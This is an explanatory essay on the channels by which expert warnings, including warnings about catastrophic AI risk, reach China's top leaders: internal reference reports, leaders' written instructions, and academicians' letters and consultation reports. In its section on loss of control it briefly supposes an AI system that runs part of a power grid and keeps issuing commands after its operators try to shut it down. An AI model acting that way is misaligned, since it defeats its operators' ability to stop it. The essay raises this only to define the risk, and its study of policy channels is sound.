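# How expert warnings about technology risk reach China's top leaders

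## How advice reaches China's top leaders

China's top leaders get expert advice on technology mainly through short written reports, most of them secret. Scientists, scholars and officials write the reports, and party offices in Beijing select and edit a small number to send to the leaders. Some experts also write to leaders directly or lecture to them. Any warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster would have to reach the leaders through the same channels, which outsiders know only in part.

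### The leading bodies

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the government. Its Central Committee meets for only a few days at a time, and the Politburo carries out the committee's functions between meetings. The Politburo has about two dozen members, seven of whom form its Standing Committee, China's highest decision-making body (Outlook India, *China's Politburo Explained*). Xi Jinping heads both as general secretary. The membership can change with little notice. Xi's purges had left the Politburo with no military member until the Central Committee promoted General Zhang Shengmin to it on 29 October 2026 (NPR, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, 2026).

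The State Council, China's central government, includes the premier, the vice-premiers and the ministries, and has its own General Office and research office. Under Xi, power has shifted toward the party. *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office* (Tsai, 2026) suggests that Xi uses the party's General Office to restrain the State Council. If so, a warning that reaches only a ministry or the premier's staff still has to reach the party leadership.

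### The offices that handle the paper

The General Office of the party's Central Committee guards the leaders, organises their meetings, and collects and circulates what they read. Cai Qi has directed it since March 2023 and also sits on the Standing Committee. Mai (2026), in *Why the new party academy role*, ranks him fifth in the party and calls him Xi's chief of staff; in June 2026 he also took over the Central Party School, the main academy for officials.

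This office's Secretarial Bureau keeps a duty room open day and night to receive reports from the provinces, which can send only a limited number. The southern region of Guangxi, for example, may ordinarily send two a day. The bureau also has more than 200 "reporting points" in local departments, companies and schools, whose staff can report directly to Beijing so that no office in between can cut what they write. Tsai got both figures from unnamed officials interviewed in 2017. The Research Office compiles reports at leaders' request, so a leader could order one on AI risk without waiting for somebody to send it.

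General Office staff then select and combine the incoming material for classified journals, as Taotao Zhao and Ke Xiao describe in *Does academic opinion matter?* in Melbourne Asia Review. More secret journals have fewer readers; according to The China Story, an online reference work, top-secret material generally goes to Politburo members and provincial party secretaries. An expert's report may therefore reach leaders as a passage in a digest that someone else compiled.

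Each leader also has personal secretaries, or *mishu*. Li (2016) defines them as office clerks who answer mail, file documents and schedule meetings. But *Lifting the veil on the CCP's personal secretary (mishu) system* (Tsai 2026) points out that people who gather a leader's information and set his agenda can influence which issues come up for decision. The most important of them, the political secretary, often directs the leader's private office, which is the first point of contact for anyone who wants to approach him. How much the secretary decides depends on the leader. Zhu Rongji, a former premier, preferred to do the work himself, while his predecessor, Li Peng, delegated much of it.

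The General Office formally assigns these secretaries and guides their work, but leaders usually choose their own, and a Standing Committee member's wishes override the guidance. The editors of the General Office and the staff of Xi's own office therefore decide what he sees. How either group judges a particular paper can only be inferred, and the membership of Xi's office must partly be inferred too. Ding Xuexiang took charge of that office in 2013 and has since moved to higher posts, and Tsai has found no credible evidence that anyone replaced him there. Closeness to Xi can also end. Zhong Shaojun became Xi's secretary in Zhejiang province and followed him to Shanghai and Beijing. Sing Tao Daily's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) lists him among those expelled from the Central Committee in October 2026.

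Letters take a separate path. Staff in the General Office's Letters and Visits Bureau read and sort letters from the public, and pass those addressed to a leader to his secretary's office. Letters from retired officials and people the leader knows personally go through the Secretarial Bureau instead, whose staff may not open them. Tsai describes a Zhejiang farmer whom Xi met while working there and encouraged to write. Xi reportedly still receives the farmer's letters. Intellectuals also write to leaders through this channel. A scientist who once got to know Xi might therefore get a letter to him unopened, while a more eminent scientist who had never met him would depend on the secretary.

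### Four routes for an expert

Expert advice can reach leaders through an internal reference report (*neican*), a confidential paper for officials of a given rank. A leader may respond with a written instruction (*pishi*), a note on the document that can be anything from an acknowledgement to an order. Academicians, who are members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, can also write to leaders and contribute to consultation reports, the formal policy papers that their academies submit.

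Think tanks attached to the party and the state also send in papers. In 2015 the party's Publicity Department set up 25 national think tanks whose reports go directly to the General Office, according to one of the people Zhao and Xiao interviewed. Finally, the Politburo holds study sessions, where its members hear a lecture on a chosen subject and then Xi speaks. Wen Gao, a computer scientist who directs a large AI laboratory, has led a session on AI (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*).

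Experts and leaders also meet on ceremonial occasions. On 3 August 2026, Cai Qi visited prominent experts who were on holiday at the seaside resort of Beidaihe and passed on Xi's greetings, according to People's Daily's *Senior CPC official visits prominent experts* (2026). It is unclear whether experts use such visits to raise concerns about policy.

### From a draft to a decision

A warning has an effect only if someone writes it, an office forwards it, and a leader reads it, believes it, and acts on it.

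Chinese universities filed 8,878 consultation reports in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021, according to Melbourne Asia Review. About half of the 2021 reports (21,967) were adopted by a party committee or received a leader's written instruction. That figure includes local committees as well as the central one, so an adopted report may have gone no further than a city government. Zhao and Xiao add that the General Office accepts only topics that are practical, urgent and of interest to the leaders. A danger that has not yet happened and that specialists dispute fits these criteria poorly.

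A leader's written instruction on a report is the best available evidence that the report reached him. These instructions are confidential, however, and Zhao and Xiao found that even a report that receives one may not lead to any policy.

Jiang Xiaojuan, a former official who became deputy secretary-general of the State Council in 2011, describes when leaders heeded experts in a translated essay, *How Do Elite CCP Decisions Really Get Made?* She recalls that policymakers listened to scholars when most of them shared a firm opinion, as they did in 1999 on the reform of state-owned enterprises. Professional advice also counted in rare, highly specialised matters where the authorities felt unsure. Catastrophic AI risk fits more plausibly in this second group, since AI scientists disagree about how likely it is. Jiang also says leaders found that most academic advice lacked measurement. Around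 2004 she showed one of them a paper with detailed figures on how to finance social security, and he said he wished there were more studies like it.

Jiang writes that all parties agreed China had to deal better with environmental accidents, but then raised objections about growth, public spending and fairness to the poor. In her account, strict measures took hold only after Xi had put his own doctrine behind them. Jiang was on the standing committee of the national legislature when she wrote this, a position in which crediting Xi carried no risk. Her general point does not depend on that credit, though: when the interests of ministries and localities conflict, argument rarely ends the dispute, and someone at the top has to.

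### Catastrophic AI risk and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from advanced AI, through either misuse or loss of control. For example, a terrorist group could misuse an AI model to learn how to make a biological weapon. Chinese technical bodies have described this danger. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that two organisations under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. The framework warns that extremists may acquire weapons knowledge through AI, and proposes that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data.

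Loss of control (*shikong*) means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. For example, a system that runs part of a power grid might keep issuing commands after its operators have tried to shut it down. The framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations".

Chinese officials also use the term "loss of control" more loosely. The same drafters write of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This refers to the spread of dangerous knowledge, which can happen even when an AI system does exactly what its user asks. A Chinese text that mentions loss of control therefore may not be about an AI system that nobody can stop.

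### One word for safety and security

A worse difficulty is the word *anquan*, which means "safety" or "security" depending on context. English-speaking specialists generally use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and extreme harm, and "security" for protecting against hostile acts. A Chinese official who writes *anquan* can mean either of these or the political security of the party, so the translator has to choose.

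In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the party's own English version. Sheehan concluded from the clause's position that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. The clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a different section covers AI-generated content. Later commentaries were less clear. An official explainer focused on jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas an article in People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, discussed the safety of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology".

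China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against reading too much into such language. It examines the technical standards that companies must meet before launching a model. These list 31 *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. An earlier standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, places algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data alongside guidelines on answering questions about China's political system.

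The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different texts. The plenum clause appears alongside mentions of disasters and epidemics, while the standards regulate what chatbots tell the public. So the word *anquan* in a leader's speech is not, by itself, evidence of concern about catastrophe. A reader also has to look at which body issued the text, the surrounding words, and what officials later did about it.

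### What outsiders can know

Readouts, the official summaries of closed meetings, are reliable for dates, names and agreed wording, but they reveal almost nothing about what anyone argued. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that Xi delivered "an important address" and that the members unanimously approved the Politburo's progress. The numbers in a readout can sometimes be more informative. The communiqué lists 162 members and 117 alternates as attending. Neil Thomas, an analyst cited by NPR, calculated an attendance rate of 74 percent, the lowest since Mao's time and a sign of how far the purges had reached.

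Memoirs and essays by former officials show how an office worked from the inside, but they appear late and their writers are cautious. Jiang remarks that she is "not entirely sure what I can and cannot talk about openly". These accounts also become outdated. Tsai's account of leaders' private correspondents draws on the memoirs of Qi Benyu, who belonged to the group that Mao put in charge of the Cultural Revolution, and Xi's mail may look quite different.

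Interviews give better evidence of current practice, but they rest on a few people who cannot be named. Zhao and Xiao spoke to 18 officials, scholars and university administrators between 2019 and 2022. They found them through referrals from one contact to the next, which can easily keep a researcher within a single circle. Such people can explain how a report moves through the offices they know, but they cannot say what Xi thinks of it.

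Leaked or declassified reports are the most direct evidence of what leaders were told, but they do not show that a leader read them unless he wrote on the copy. Few are recent, and party offices keep confidential documents mainly on paper to prevent leaks. When investigators searched the home of Ling Jihua, who directed the General Office until 2012, they reportedly found 2,700 of the office's confidential documents.

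Academic studies bring these materials together and check them against one another, but they cannot fill gaps that all the materials share. In an older study, *Elite Information in China*, Schoenhals complained that almost nothing was known about how members of the Chinese elite regularly got the information they based decisions on. Scholars have more evidence now, though not a great deal. In 2026, Tsai could point to only one earlier monograph on the General Office, and most of its information came from memoirs and literature that were by then three decades old.

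## Internal reference reports and leaders' written instructions

An internal reference report can go from a news agency or research institute to a leader's desk, skipping most of the offices that other papers pass through. This has earned it the nickname "express route to the heavenly court". *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, by Wang Shaoguang, an emeritus professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes six proposals that changed national policy after they reached the leadership. Wang co-wrote one of the six proposals.

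### Who writes the reports

Journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, write many of the internal reference reports. They also write for the public, and editors decide which outlet suits a piece, as Dimitrov (2025) explains in *Eyes Only*. Research institutes, universities and ministries issue their own internal papers, often under plain titles such as "briefing" or "reference".

Hu Qiaomu, a former senior leader, said in a 1989 speech in the United States that leaders write instructions on three kinds of documents: papers that party and government departments send through internal networks, research by think tanks and universities, and letters from the public. His list appears in China Media Project's *Written Comments*, a dictionary entry that draws on Tsai and Liao's *Concentrating Power to Accomplish Big Things* (2016). A computer scientist's paper on AI risk would normally count as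 research, but the same warning could also appear in a ministry's work brief or a Xinhua report about an accident.

What an author may say depends on his job. In July 1953 the Central Committee gave Xinhua's journalists rules for internal reporting, and Schoenhals found in 1985 that these were still the basic charter of the agency's most important bulletin. Journalists were to cover how party policies worked in practice, people's opinions and complaints, natural disasters, hostile activities, and anything else unfit for open publication. They had to report facts without giving opinions or asking the authorities to act. Under such rules, a journalist who learned that an AI system had shut down a hospital's equipment could describe the accident but not recommend a law. Scholars have more freedom, and each of Wang's six cases began with a specific proposal.

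A Xinhua report from the late 1970s illustrates the style. It described crowds in the north-western region of Ningxia who had begun asking the gods for medicine. The reporter counted 28 places of worship in one county, with gatherings of ten to a thousand people, and 28 trucks bringing worshippers on one October night. The editors blamed a shortage of doctors and clinics.

Dimitrov describes a leaked 2011 directive that calls for the same clear, objective writing and reserves metaphor and analogy for the public press. This could be awkward for specialists warning about AI, who often compare the danger to nuclear weapons or pandemics. In an internal report, they would probably have to rely on test results and actual incidents instead.

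### How editors select and shorten

The 1953 rules let Xinhua journalists send criticism of lower party committees straight to headquarters, but journalists had to show criticism of a provincial or municipal committee to that committee first. The committee could not veto the report, but its objections went to Beijing with it. If Xinhua still works this way, a report that Shanghai's leaders had ignored an accident at an AI company would reach Beijing along with any objections from those leaders.

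Since August 1984, the provinces have sent their material to the Secretarial Bureau over dedicated confidential telephone lines, according to *Reshaping the State* (Tsai 2026). Guangxi's quota is only two items a day, so a paper on AI from a university there would have to compete with news of protests and public opinion. The General Office rewards informants at its direct reporting points when leaders approve of what they sent. This gives informants a reason to send information that leaders already want, though Tsai does not say how often they do so.

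Outsiders rarely see both an expert's draft and the version that leaders received, so they can only infer what editors cut. An editor who has to reduce ten pages to one will probably keep the conclusion and drop the reasons for doubting it. Much of an expert's message about catastrophic AI risk is about how uncertain the danger is, so a shortened version could easily make the danger sound either imminent or fanciful.

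Couriers deliver the finished papers by hand. The Confidential Communication Bureau, another part of the General Office, delivers large items itself and leaves documents to a special post office that dates from 1956 and whose couriers used to be armed. One of the Secretarial Bureau's eleven departments handles the general secretary's paperwork and deals with his office. It is probably the last department to handle a report before Xi's own staff receive it.

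### The serials and their readers

The party's secrecy grades run from *neibu* (for internal circulation) through *mimi* (confidential) and *jimi* (secret) to *juemi* (top secret). Xinhua publishes at several of these levels. Its best-known internal serial, *Neibu cankao* (Internal Reference), was classified as secret. Schoenhals estimated that it had perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 readers, though he relied partly on Chinese informants whose reliability he could not verify.

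Xinhua also informs leaders about events abroad. An undated Federation of American Scientists profile, *New China News Agency*, lists a daily serial, *Cankao ziliao* (Reference Materials), and a twice-weekly one with articles by Xinhua's correspondents around the world. The table below lists the main serials about which some information is public.

| Serial and publisher | Contents | Known readers | Described by |
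|---|---|---|---|
| *Neibu cankao* (Internal Reference), Xinhua | Domestic news, especially problems | Originally Central Committee members and the standing committees of provincial parties | Dimitrov; Schoenhals |
| *Cankao ziliao* (Reference Materials), Xinhua | Foreign news in translation | A wider circle of officials, as well as top leaders | Schoenhals |
| *Guoji neican* (Internal Reference on International Affairs), Xinhua | Articles by correspondents abroad | Not public | Federation of American Scientists |
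| *Yuqing guancha* (Public Opinion Observation), Xinhua | Weekly analysis of the internet and social media | Party and government officials | Dimitrov |
| *Cankao xiaoxi* (Reference News), Xinhua | Foreign news | Restricted at first; on sale at newspaper kiosks by the late 1970s | Dimitrov |
| *Qingkuang huibian* (Situation Summary), People's Daily | News with journalists' own comments | Not public | Schoenhals |

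The People's Daily bulletin would suit a warning better in one respect, because its journalists could add opinions and appraisals to the facts. The newspaper had dropped an earlier bulletin in the 1950s because it duplicated Xinhua's. By the 1980s, the party's anti-corruption body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, also had a bulletin. Its staff gave writers the raw facts of misconduct at higher levels than Xinhua covered. Schoenhals could not learn the bulletin's name.

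Warnings could also reach leaders through the foreign serials. If a group of prominent foreign scientists warned that AI could escape human control, a Xinhua translator could put the statement before leaders without a Chinese expert having to draft a report. It is not known whether this has happened, and a leader might discount a foreign warning as an attempt to slow China down.

### From Mao's time to Xi's

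Dimitrov analysed 3,612 issues of *Neibu cankao* from September 1949 to December 1964, which survive in a collection in Hong Kong. Schoenhals, who never saw a copy, had earlier estimated that it began in 1951 by counting back from two issues whose numbers and dates he knew. The issues Dimitrov analysed most often report hostile opinions about the party, but they also cover famine, shortages, corruption and ethnic unrest. In those years, People's Daily reported little besides the party's achievements.

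Mao Zedong valued the bulletin and used it for his own purposes. In February 1953 he praised Xinhua for exposing abuses of power by rural officials. In December 1959 he had the bulletin print a report on pig breeding, along with his own letter urging party leaders at every level to consider expanding pig breeding. A leader could use the bulletin this way to bring an idea to his colleagues without issuing a formal order.

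Mao could also stop reports on a subject. In 1962 Xinhua was sending leaders favourable reports on "responsibility systems", under which farming households took charge of their own plots and output. Mao opposed the policy and seems to have feared that the reports would win over his colleagues. He forbade Xinhua to publish more of them. Schoenhals concluded that whoever controlled the bulletin's contents held considerable political power.

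Internal reports could also mislead by alarming their readers. In 1959 Mao told provincial party secretaries that Xinhua had exaggerated the unrest at Beijing University two years earlier and had frightened him unduly. He suggested that this had contributed to the decision to launch the Anti-Rightist Campaign, in which the party persecuted many thousands of its critics. This warning did persuade China's top leader to act, perhaps because it concerned a threat to the party's rule.

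The internal press survived the Cultural Revolution, even though some radicals wanted to shut it down. In 1966 the vice-premier Chen Yi called *Cankao ziliao* "our daily bread". The reports multiplied after Mao's death, and Wang thinks this was because a modern economy was too complicated for a small circle of advisers. In 1980 a group of young researchers, many of them well-connected children of officials and influential intellectuals, began doing fieldwork in the countryside with support from the Central Committee's own research staff. Their reports went directly to central leaders and informed a national conference on rural policy in 1981.

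There is less evidence from Xi's time. In 2014 a leak from the propaganda department of Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, showed that Xinhua was still producing classified bulletins for both central and local officials. The local bulletin drew on a system that monitored more than 700 print publications and 300 websites, and that found 1,576 items about Jiujiang in a single week. A fear about AI that spread widely on social media would probably appear in such a bulletin, but as public opinion to be managed.

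### What a leader may write on a report

A leader can ignore a report, read it and do nothing, or write on it. The smallest mark he can make is a signature or a circle around his own name on the circulation list. Either one shows that the report reached him, but not how closely he read it.

A fuller instruction may express what Chinese officials call the leader's attitude (*taidu*), approve a course of action, or say what should happen and which office should do it. It may also simply send the paper on to someone else. Suppose that a leader receives a report on an AI model that can help a novice to make a dangerous virus. "This deserves attention" would tell officials that he takes the matter seriously, but they would have to guess what he wanted. "The internet regulator is to study this and report within a month" would give one organisation a task and a deadline. (Both wordings are invented.)

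Once a leader has commented, the matter takes priority, and lower-level officials can cite his words when they need money or cooperation. According to China Media Project, officials and their private secretaries work hard to get such comments for this reason. Researchers want them too, because universities and think tanks treat them as a mark of success.

Using Xinhua's yearbooks, Dimitrov calculated that central leaders wrote instructions on 1,460 of the agency's internal reports in 2005 and 4,557 in 2011, an increase from four a day to about twelve. He offers the figures as evidence against the cliché that communist leaders ignore the information they receive.

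The figures show that leaders respond. However, Xinhua has an incentive to report a high count, and without the total number of reports, nobody can calculate what share got a response. The figures cover all the central leaders together and may include many short notes that led to no action. They also predate Xi's rule. Dimitrov writes that leaders have given these reports even more attention since then, but he provides no later total.

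### Tsai's model

Tsai (2015), in *The CCP's Neican/Pishi Model*, treats internal reports and written instructions as a single pattern of policy-making that he considers unique to China. A leader receives information or a proposal in the report and sends his decision back down in the instruction. According to Dimitrov, who cites the article, a report automatically gains the status of a policy document under the bureaucracy's internal rules once a leader has written an instruction on it. A scholar's paper can therefore gain official force without a vote, a public debate or a new law.

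Tsai and Liao connect the practice with Deng Xiaoping's maxim about concentrating power to accomplish big things. A convinced leader can set several ministries to work at once. This would help with AI risk, since a government might have to respond to a dangerous system within days.

The model best explains what happens after a leader has taken an interest, and explains less about the many reports that no leader answers. It is compatible with Zhao and Xiao's finding that a report with an instruction may still lead to no policy. Formal status lets officials act on a report, but it does not settle disputes between ministries or fund the work. A busy office may also answer a vague instruction with another report.

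### Two reports that preceded new policies

In 1987 Wang Jian, a deputy researcher at an economic institute under the state planning commission, proposed that China open more of its coast to foreign trade and build up a processing industry there that would import materials and export goods on a large scale. Xinhua carried his paper as an internal report, and it attracted close attention from the top leaders.

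In January 1988 Deng Xiaoping issued a directive calling for bold and rapid action on the coast. The Politburo approved a coastal development strategy on 6 February, and the State Council held a conference about it on 4 March. Two weeks later the State Council enlarged the coastal open zones in a circular that covered 140 cities and counties and raised the zones' population to 160 million. Wang Jian received an award as one of the country's outstanding young people that year.

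Wang Shaoguang, who tells this story, does not say which editor chose the paper or who showed it to Deng. It is also unclear whether Deng wrote his directive on Wang Jian's report or on a later document. The State Council's circular concerned "the Expansion of the Scope" of the open zones, so the zones already existed. The report may have persuaded leaders to go faster in a direction they had already chosen.

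The second report, by Wang Shaoguang himself and the economist Hu Angang, was about state capacity, roughly a government's ability to raise revenue and carry out its decisions. Xinhua published it internally in mid-June 1993, while Wang was teaching at Yale University. Wang says that it drew considerable attention from top decision-makers and became a vital reference for the tax and budget reforms that followed, and that the government adopted six of its seven recommendations.

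That is an impressive record, but it is hard to check. Wang mentions no written instruction and names no leader who read the study. The central government was short of money and had its own reasons to reform taxes, so some of the six recommendations might have become policy anyway. Wang's account does show that a successful report can give its author access to leaders, who often invited Hu to policy meetings afterwards. In 1994 Hu attacked the privileges of the special economic zones. The party committee and newspaper of Shenzhen, the most prominent zone, criticised him persistently, but according to Wang, central leaders still accepted most of his proposals.

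Both proposals offered leaders something they could plausibly want, faster growth in 1987 and more revenue in 1993. An expert who wanted limits on advanced AI would be asking leaders to give something up.

### The reports that failed

Wang chose his cases to show that internal reports influence policy, so he left out those that had no effect. His six successes might have come from a hundred reports or a hundred thousand. The cases show that the route can work, but AI scientists cannot use them to estimate their own chances.

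Failed reports leave few traces because nearly everyone who knows about them has to keep quiet. According to a blog post quoted by China Digital Times, internal reports are state secrets, which officials may not discuss openly. The post concerns an exception, in which news media in Fujian province publicly attacked a Xinhua internal report and the report's author agreed to an interview. Another exception is Mao's ban on the farming reports, which is on record because Red Guards, the young radicals of the Cultural Revolution, printed it in a pamphlet.

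No internal report on catastrophic AI risk appears to have leaked, and it is hard to tell why. Experts may have sent none, a General Office editor may have set aside every one they sent, or several may have reached Xi and remain secret.

### What a report on AI risk would need

The known successes suggest some practical requirements, though without the failures for comparison they are only a rough guide.

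A report needs a sponsor inside the system who is willing to pass it on. In September 1984 a young economist, Hua Sheng, and his colleagues had an idea for freeing some prices while the state adjusted others. Hua took it to Zhang Jinfu, the secretary-general of the party's leading group on economic policy, and the State Council adopted a version of the plan in March 1985. An AI researcher's sponsor might be a Xinhua editor, a senior official in a science ministry, or a leader's secretary. The sponsor also risks looking foolish if the danger does not appear.

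The report also has to be short. Central leaders who annotate a dozen Xinhua papers a day, on top of their other reading, cannot study a technical appendix for each one. The expert has to state the danger, the evidence and the request near the beginning. If he writes *shikong*, he should specify a system that people cannot stop, or a reader might take it to mean the spread of dangerous knowledge and order stricter censorship.

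A warning with no remedy gives a leader little to approve. If a report says only that advanced AI may threaten humanity, he may just circle his name to show he has read it. He can accept or reject a proposal that developers test whether their most capable models can help with biological weapons, and delay the release of any that fail. A Xinhua report of an incident could first show that the problem is real, and an expert's paper could then propose the response.

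Finally, the proposal should name an organisation to carry it out. Wang's account of China's bankruptcy law shows why. Cao Siyuan, a researcher at a State Council institute, got his proposal to the government in 1984 through a member of the national legislature. The State Council gave it to its centre for economic regulations, which held six seminars with the ministries concerned. Its leaders agreed to draft a law, and Cao joined the drafting group. Even so, 41 of the 50 speakers at the legislature's first review of the draft objected. Cao sent his book on the subject to every member of the standing committee and telephoned each one. In December 1986 the committee passed a revised version by 101 votes to none, with nine abstentions.

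It is less obvious which agency should be responsible for AI. The internet regulator already supervises chatbots' public output and could treat loss of control as another content risk. A science or industry ministry would understand the technology better but also wants Chinese companies to succeed. If a leader's instruction names several bodies but puts none in charge, each can wait for the others to act.

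## Letters and consultation reports from academicians

Academicians can write to a leader on any subject at any time, alone or with colleagues. They can also work on a consultation report. Their academy has to approve the project before the research starts and check the result before it goes to the leadership. A letter is faster, but nobody has to answer it. A report usually takes a year or more and carries the academy's name.

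A leader can write an instruction on a letter or a consultation report, but a letter must first get past his secretary. According to Wang Shaoguang, some researchers use their prestige and connections to send confidential letters or give private advice outside the documented channels. He also mentions the "Directly Managed Experts of the Party Central Committee", a small group whom the leaders chose as their highest-level advisers, and thinks they have much more influence than other scholars. Yi Gang, who later ran the central bank, joined the group in 2005. At least one eminent AI scientist, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, has exchanged letters with Xi.

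### How an academy commissions a report

The Chinese Academy of Engineering has the rank of a ministry and answers directly to the State Council, according to its accounts for 2023 (中国工程院, 2024). Its procedure is the better documented of the two, because it publishes its rules for consultation projects (中国工程院, 2025).

Each year a consultation committee draws up a list of topics. Some come from the Central Committee and the State Council, and others from the academy's party group, the consultation committee itself or the ministries. Academicians can also suggest topics, but the academy's divisions, which group members by field, vet these suggestions first. After a team applies, reviewers examine its plan and budget, the consultation committee makes a recommendation, and the party group decides.

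A "major" project normally needs at least ten academicians from three divisions and lasts one or two years. A "key" project needs five academicians and lasts up to a year. A computer scientist worried about loss of control would therefore need at least four fellow academicians to join. As an exception, the academy lets a senior expert who is not an academician lead a project in a new field or one where it has no members. Research on catastrophic AI risk might well qualify.

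The party group can also set up an urgent project to respond to a sudden event or to carry out a decision by the central leadership. An accident involving an AI system would count as a sudden event, but a forecast of one might not.

At the end of a project, the team submits a full report and a short version of about 3,000 Chinese characters. A major project must normally also produce at least one proposal for the Central Committee and the State Council, for example through the serial *Proposals from Academicians of the Chinese Academy of Engineering*. The findings of a key project go to ministries or provincial governments instead. A team may use other channels if it sends the academy a copy.

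The academy keeps some control over the results afterwards. Under its general rules on academicians' advice (中国工程院, 2025), it normally owns the copyright, and state secrecy law applies. Teams may publish findings only cautiously and within limits. An academician whose report on AI risk got no answer could not simply turn it into a public appeal.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences works in a similar way. Rao Zihe, who studies the structure of disease-causing microbes and chairs the academy's consultation committee, described the arrangement in an interview with the academy's *Bulletin* (《中国科学院院刊》编辑部, *饶子和：建设战略人才力量 传承“求真”科学精神*, 2025). His committee and the academicians' presidium do the overall planning, while the standing committees of the divisions choose topics, organise teams and check their writing. A policy institute within the academy provides research support. The academy started its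 first consultation projects in 1986 and set up the committee in 1995.

Rao says academicians advise the state in a tradition of telling the truth and giving evidence. In the interview, he mentions AI as one of several strategic fields in which China should track and recruit the world's best scientists.

The process can take three years, which is too slow for a report on the dangers of a particular AI model. In April 2017, the academy launched a study, led by Rao, of how China funds basic research, and it later printed the study among its reports from 2020.

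### How many reports, and how many answers

Academicians of the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced nearly 400 consultation reports and proposals in about ten years, according to Wang Yangzong's history of the academy's membership, *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献* (2025). That is about 40 a year, a tiny fraction of the universities' output, so an academician's report competes with far fewer others, at least until it leaves the academy.

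Wang Yangzong, who directs the academy's centre for studying its own history, writes that central leaders and ministries valued these reports. He does not say how many received written instructions.

Both academies have reasons to want that number to be high. The engineering academy tells its project teams, and the institutions that host them, to actively seek a written instruction or adoption by a ministry. Its Guangdong institute (中国工程科技发展战略广东研究院, 2025) requires any team that accepts one of its larger grants for 2026, worth between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, to obtain at least one "affirmative" instruction from a serving party or state leader, the head of a ministry or a leader of the province. The institute also wants each team to include somebody who has already written a successful proposal.

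If the institute enforces this condition, nearly all the projects it completes will have a written instruction, so the success rate will be useless as a measure of influence. The condition also discourages unwelcome advice. Guangdong is home to some of China's largest technology companies, and a team that urged the province to slow them down would risk failing to deliver what it had promised. The institute's guide for applicants includes ethics and governance in its description of AI research, but the specific AI projects it suggests are about using the technology to promote innovation and improve the province's textile and clothing industry.

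### The national advisory commission

The National Science and Technology Advisory Commission sits closer to the top leaders than either academy's consultation committee. The party and state reorganisation of March 2023 kept this existing body to serve the Central Committee's major decisions on science and technology, according to CSET's translation of the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). It reports to the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the same plan created.

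That new commission reports directly to the Politburo and has had the highest authority over science and technology policy since March 2023, according to *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023). On paper, it is the only body between the advisers and the Politburo. The plan does not specify who chooses the advisers, whether they may raise subjects unasked, or whether other scientists can send them papers. The science ministry also runs the commission's daily business, so ministry officials may well see the advisers' work first.

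The reorganisation also changed the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, where a warning about AI might seem to belong. The commission had been a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council and became an expert committee under the Central Science and Technology Commission. Its experts are now closer to the party leadership but no longer have a formal role in making decisions.

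### The letter behind the 863 Program

Scientists' letters have sometimes achieved a great deal without a commissioned project behind them, partly because members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gained a recognised right to advise the government in the 1980s. Early in that decade, the members chose the academy's leadership and had the final say over how it was run. In January 1984, vice-premier Fang Yi told them that instead of governing the academy, they would become the state's highest advisory body on science and technology.

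On 3 March 1986, four of these members wrote to the leadership. Wang Ganchang was a nuclear physicist who had helped develop China's first atomic bomb, and Wang Daheng was the country's leading specialist in optics. Chen Fangyun had designed the system that tracked China's first satellite, and Yang Jiachi worked on automatic control and spaceflight. They proposed that China follow foreign progress in strategic technologies and develop its own high-tech sector faster. The United States had recently begun its Strategic Defense Initiative, a large missile defence research programme, and European governments had started a joint technology programme.

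Deng Xiaoping replied two days later. "This is a matter of swift decision-making without any delays," he wrote, in the translation accompanying Wang Shaoguang's account. Over the next six months, the Central Committee and the State Council brought together more than 200 experts to work out a plan. The plan went through three rounds of scientific and technical review before the leadership approved it as the National High-Tech R&D Program, known as the 863 Program after the year and month of the letter. The program supported Chinese high technology for the next two decades.

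The letter probably had more effect than almost any other, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The scientists who wrote it had built weapons and satellites for the state, so Deng had strong reasons to trust their judgement. They asked him to do more of something he already favoured, as foreign governments were doing. Deng also did not have to settle the details, because his note committed officials to act quickly and the 200 experts could work out afterwards which technologies to support and how much to spend.

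AI scientists could write a similar letter asking for a national research programme on keeping advanced AI under control. Like the 1986 letter, it would offer the leadership a new capability and give ministries and laboratories money to compete for.

### Other requests for something new

Before the 863 letter, 32 scientists who had just received an award for fieldwork wrote to the Central Committee and the State Council on 7 February 1984. Their letter, "Marching to Antarctica", asked for a research station and a budget of 110 million yuan over ten years. The signatories included Sun Honglie, then a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

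At least five leaders wrote comments on the letter, among them the premier, Zhao Ziyang, and two future members of the Standing Committee, Li Peng and Qiao Shi. The government was short of money, and a polar station was not expected to bring a quick economic return. The leaders approved it anyway, on a smaller budget, and the Great Wall Station opened on 14 February 1985, just over a year after the scientists wrote.

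The leaders had a diplomatic reason to agree. China had joined the Antarctic Treaty in June 1983, but without a station it could only take part in discussions, not vote. This was embarrassing, and the letter may have led the government to build a station sooner than it otherwise would have.

Wang Yangzong describes two more letters of the same kind. In 1981, 89 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked for a fund to support basic research across the country. The academy set one up the following year, and that fund became the basis for the National Natural Science Foundation in 1986. In April 1992, six members proposed an academy for engineers. Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, took an interest, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering opened in June 1994.

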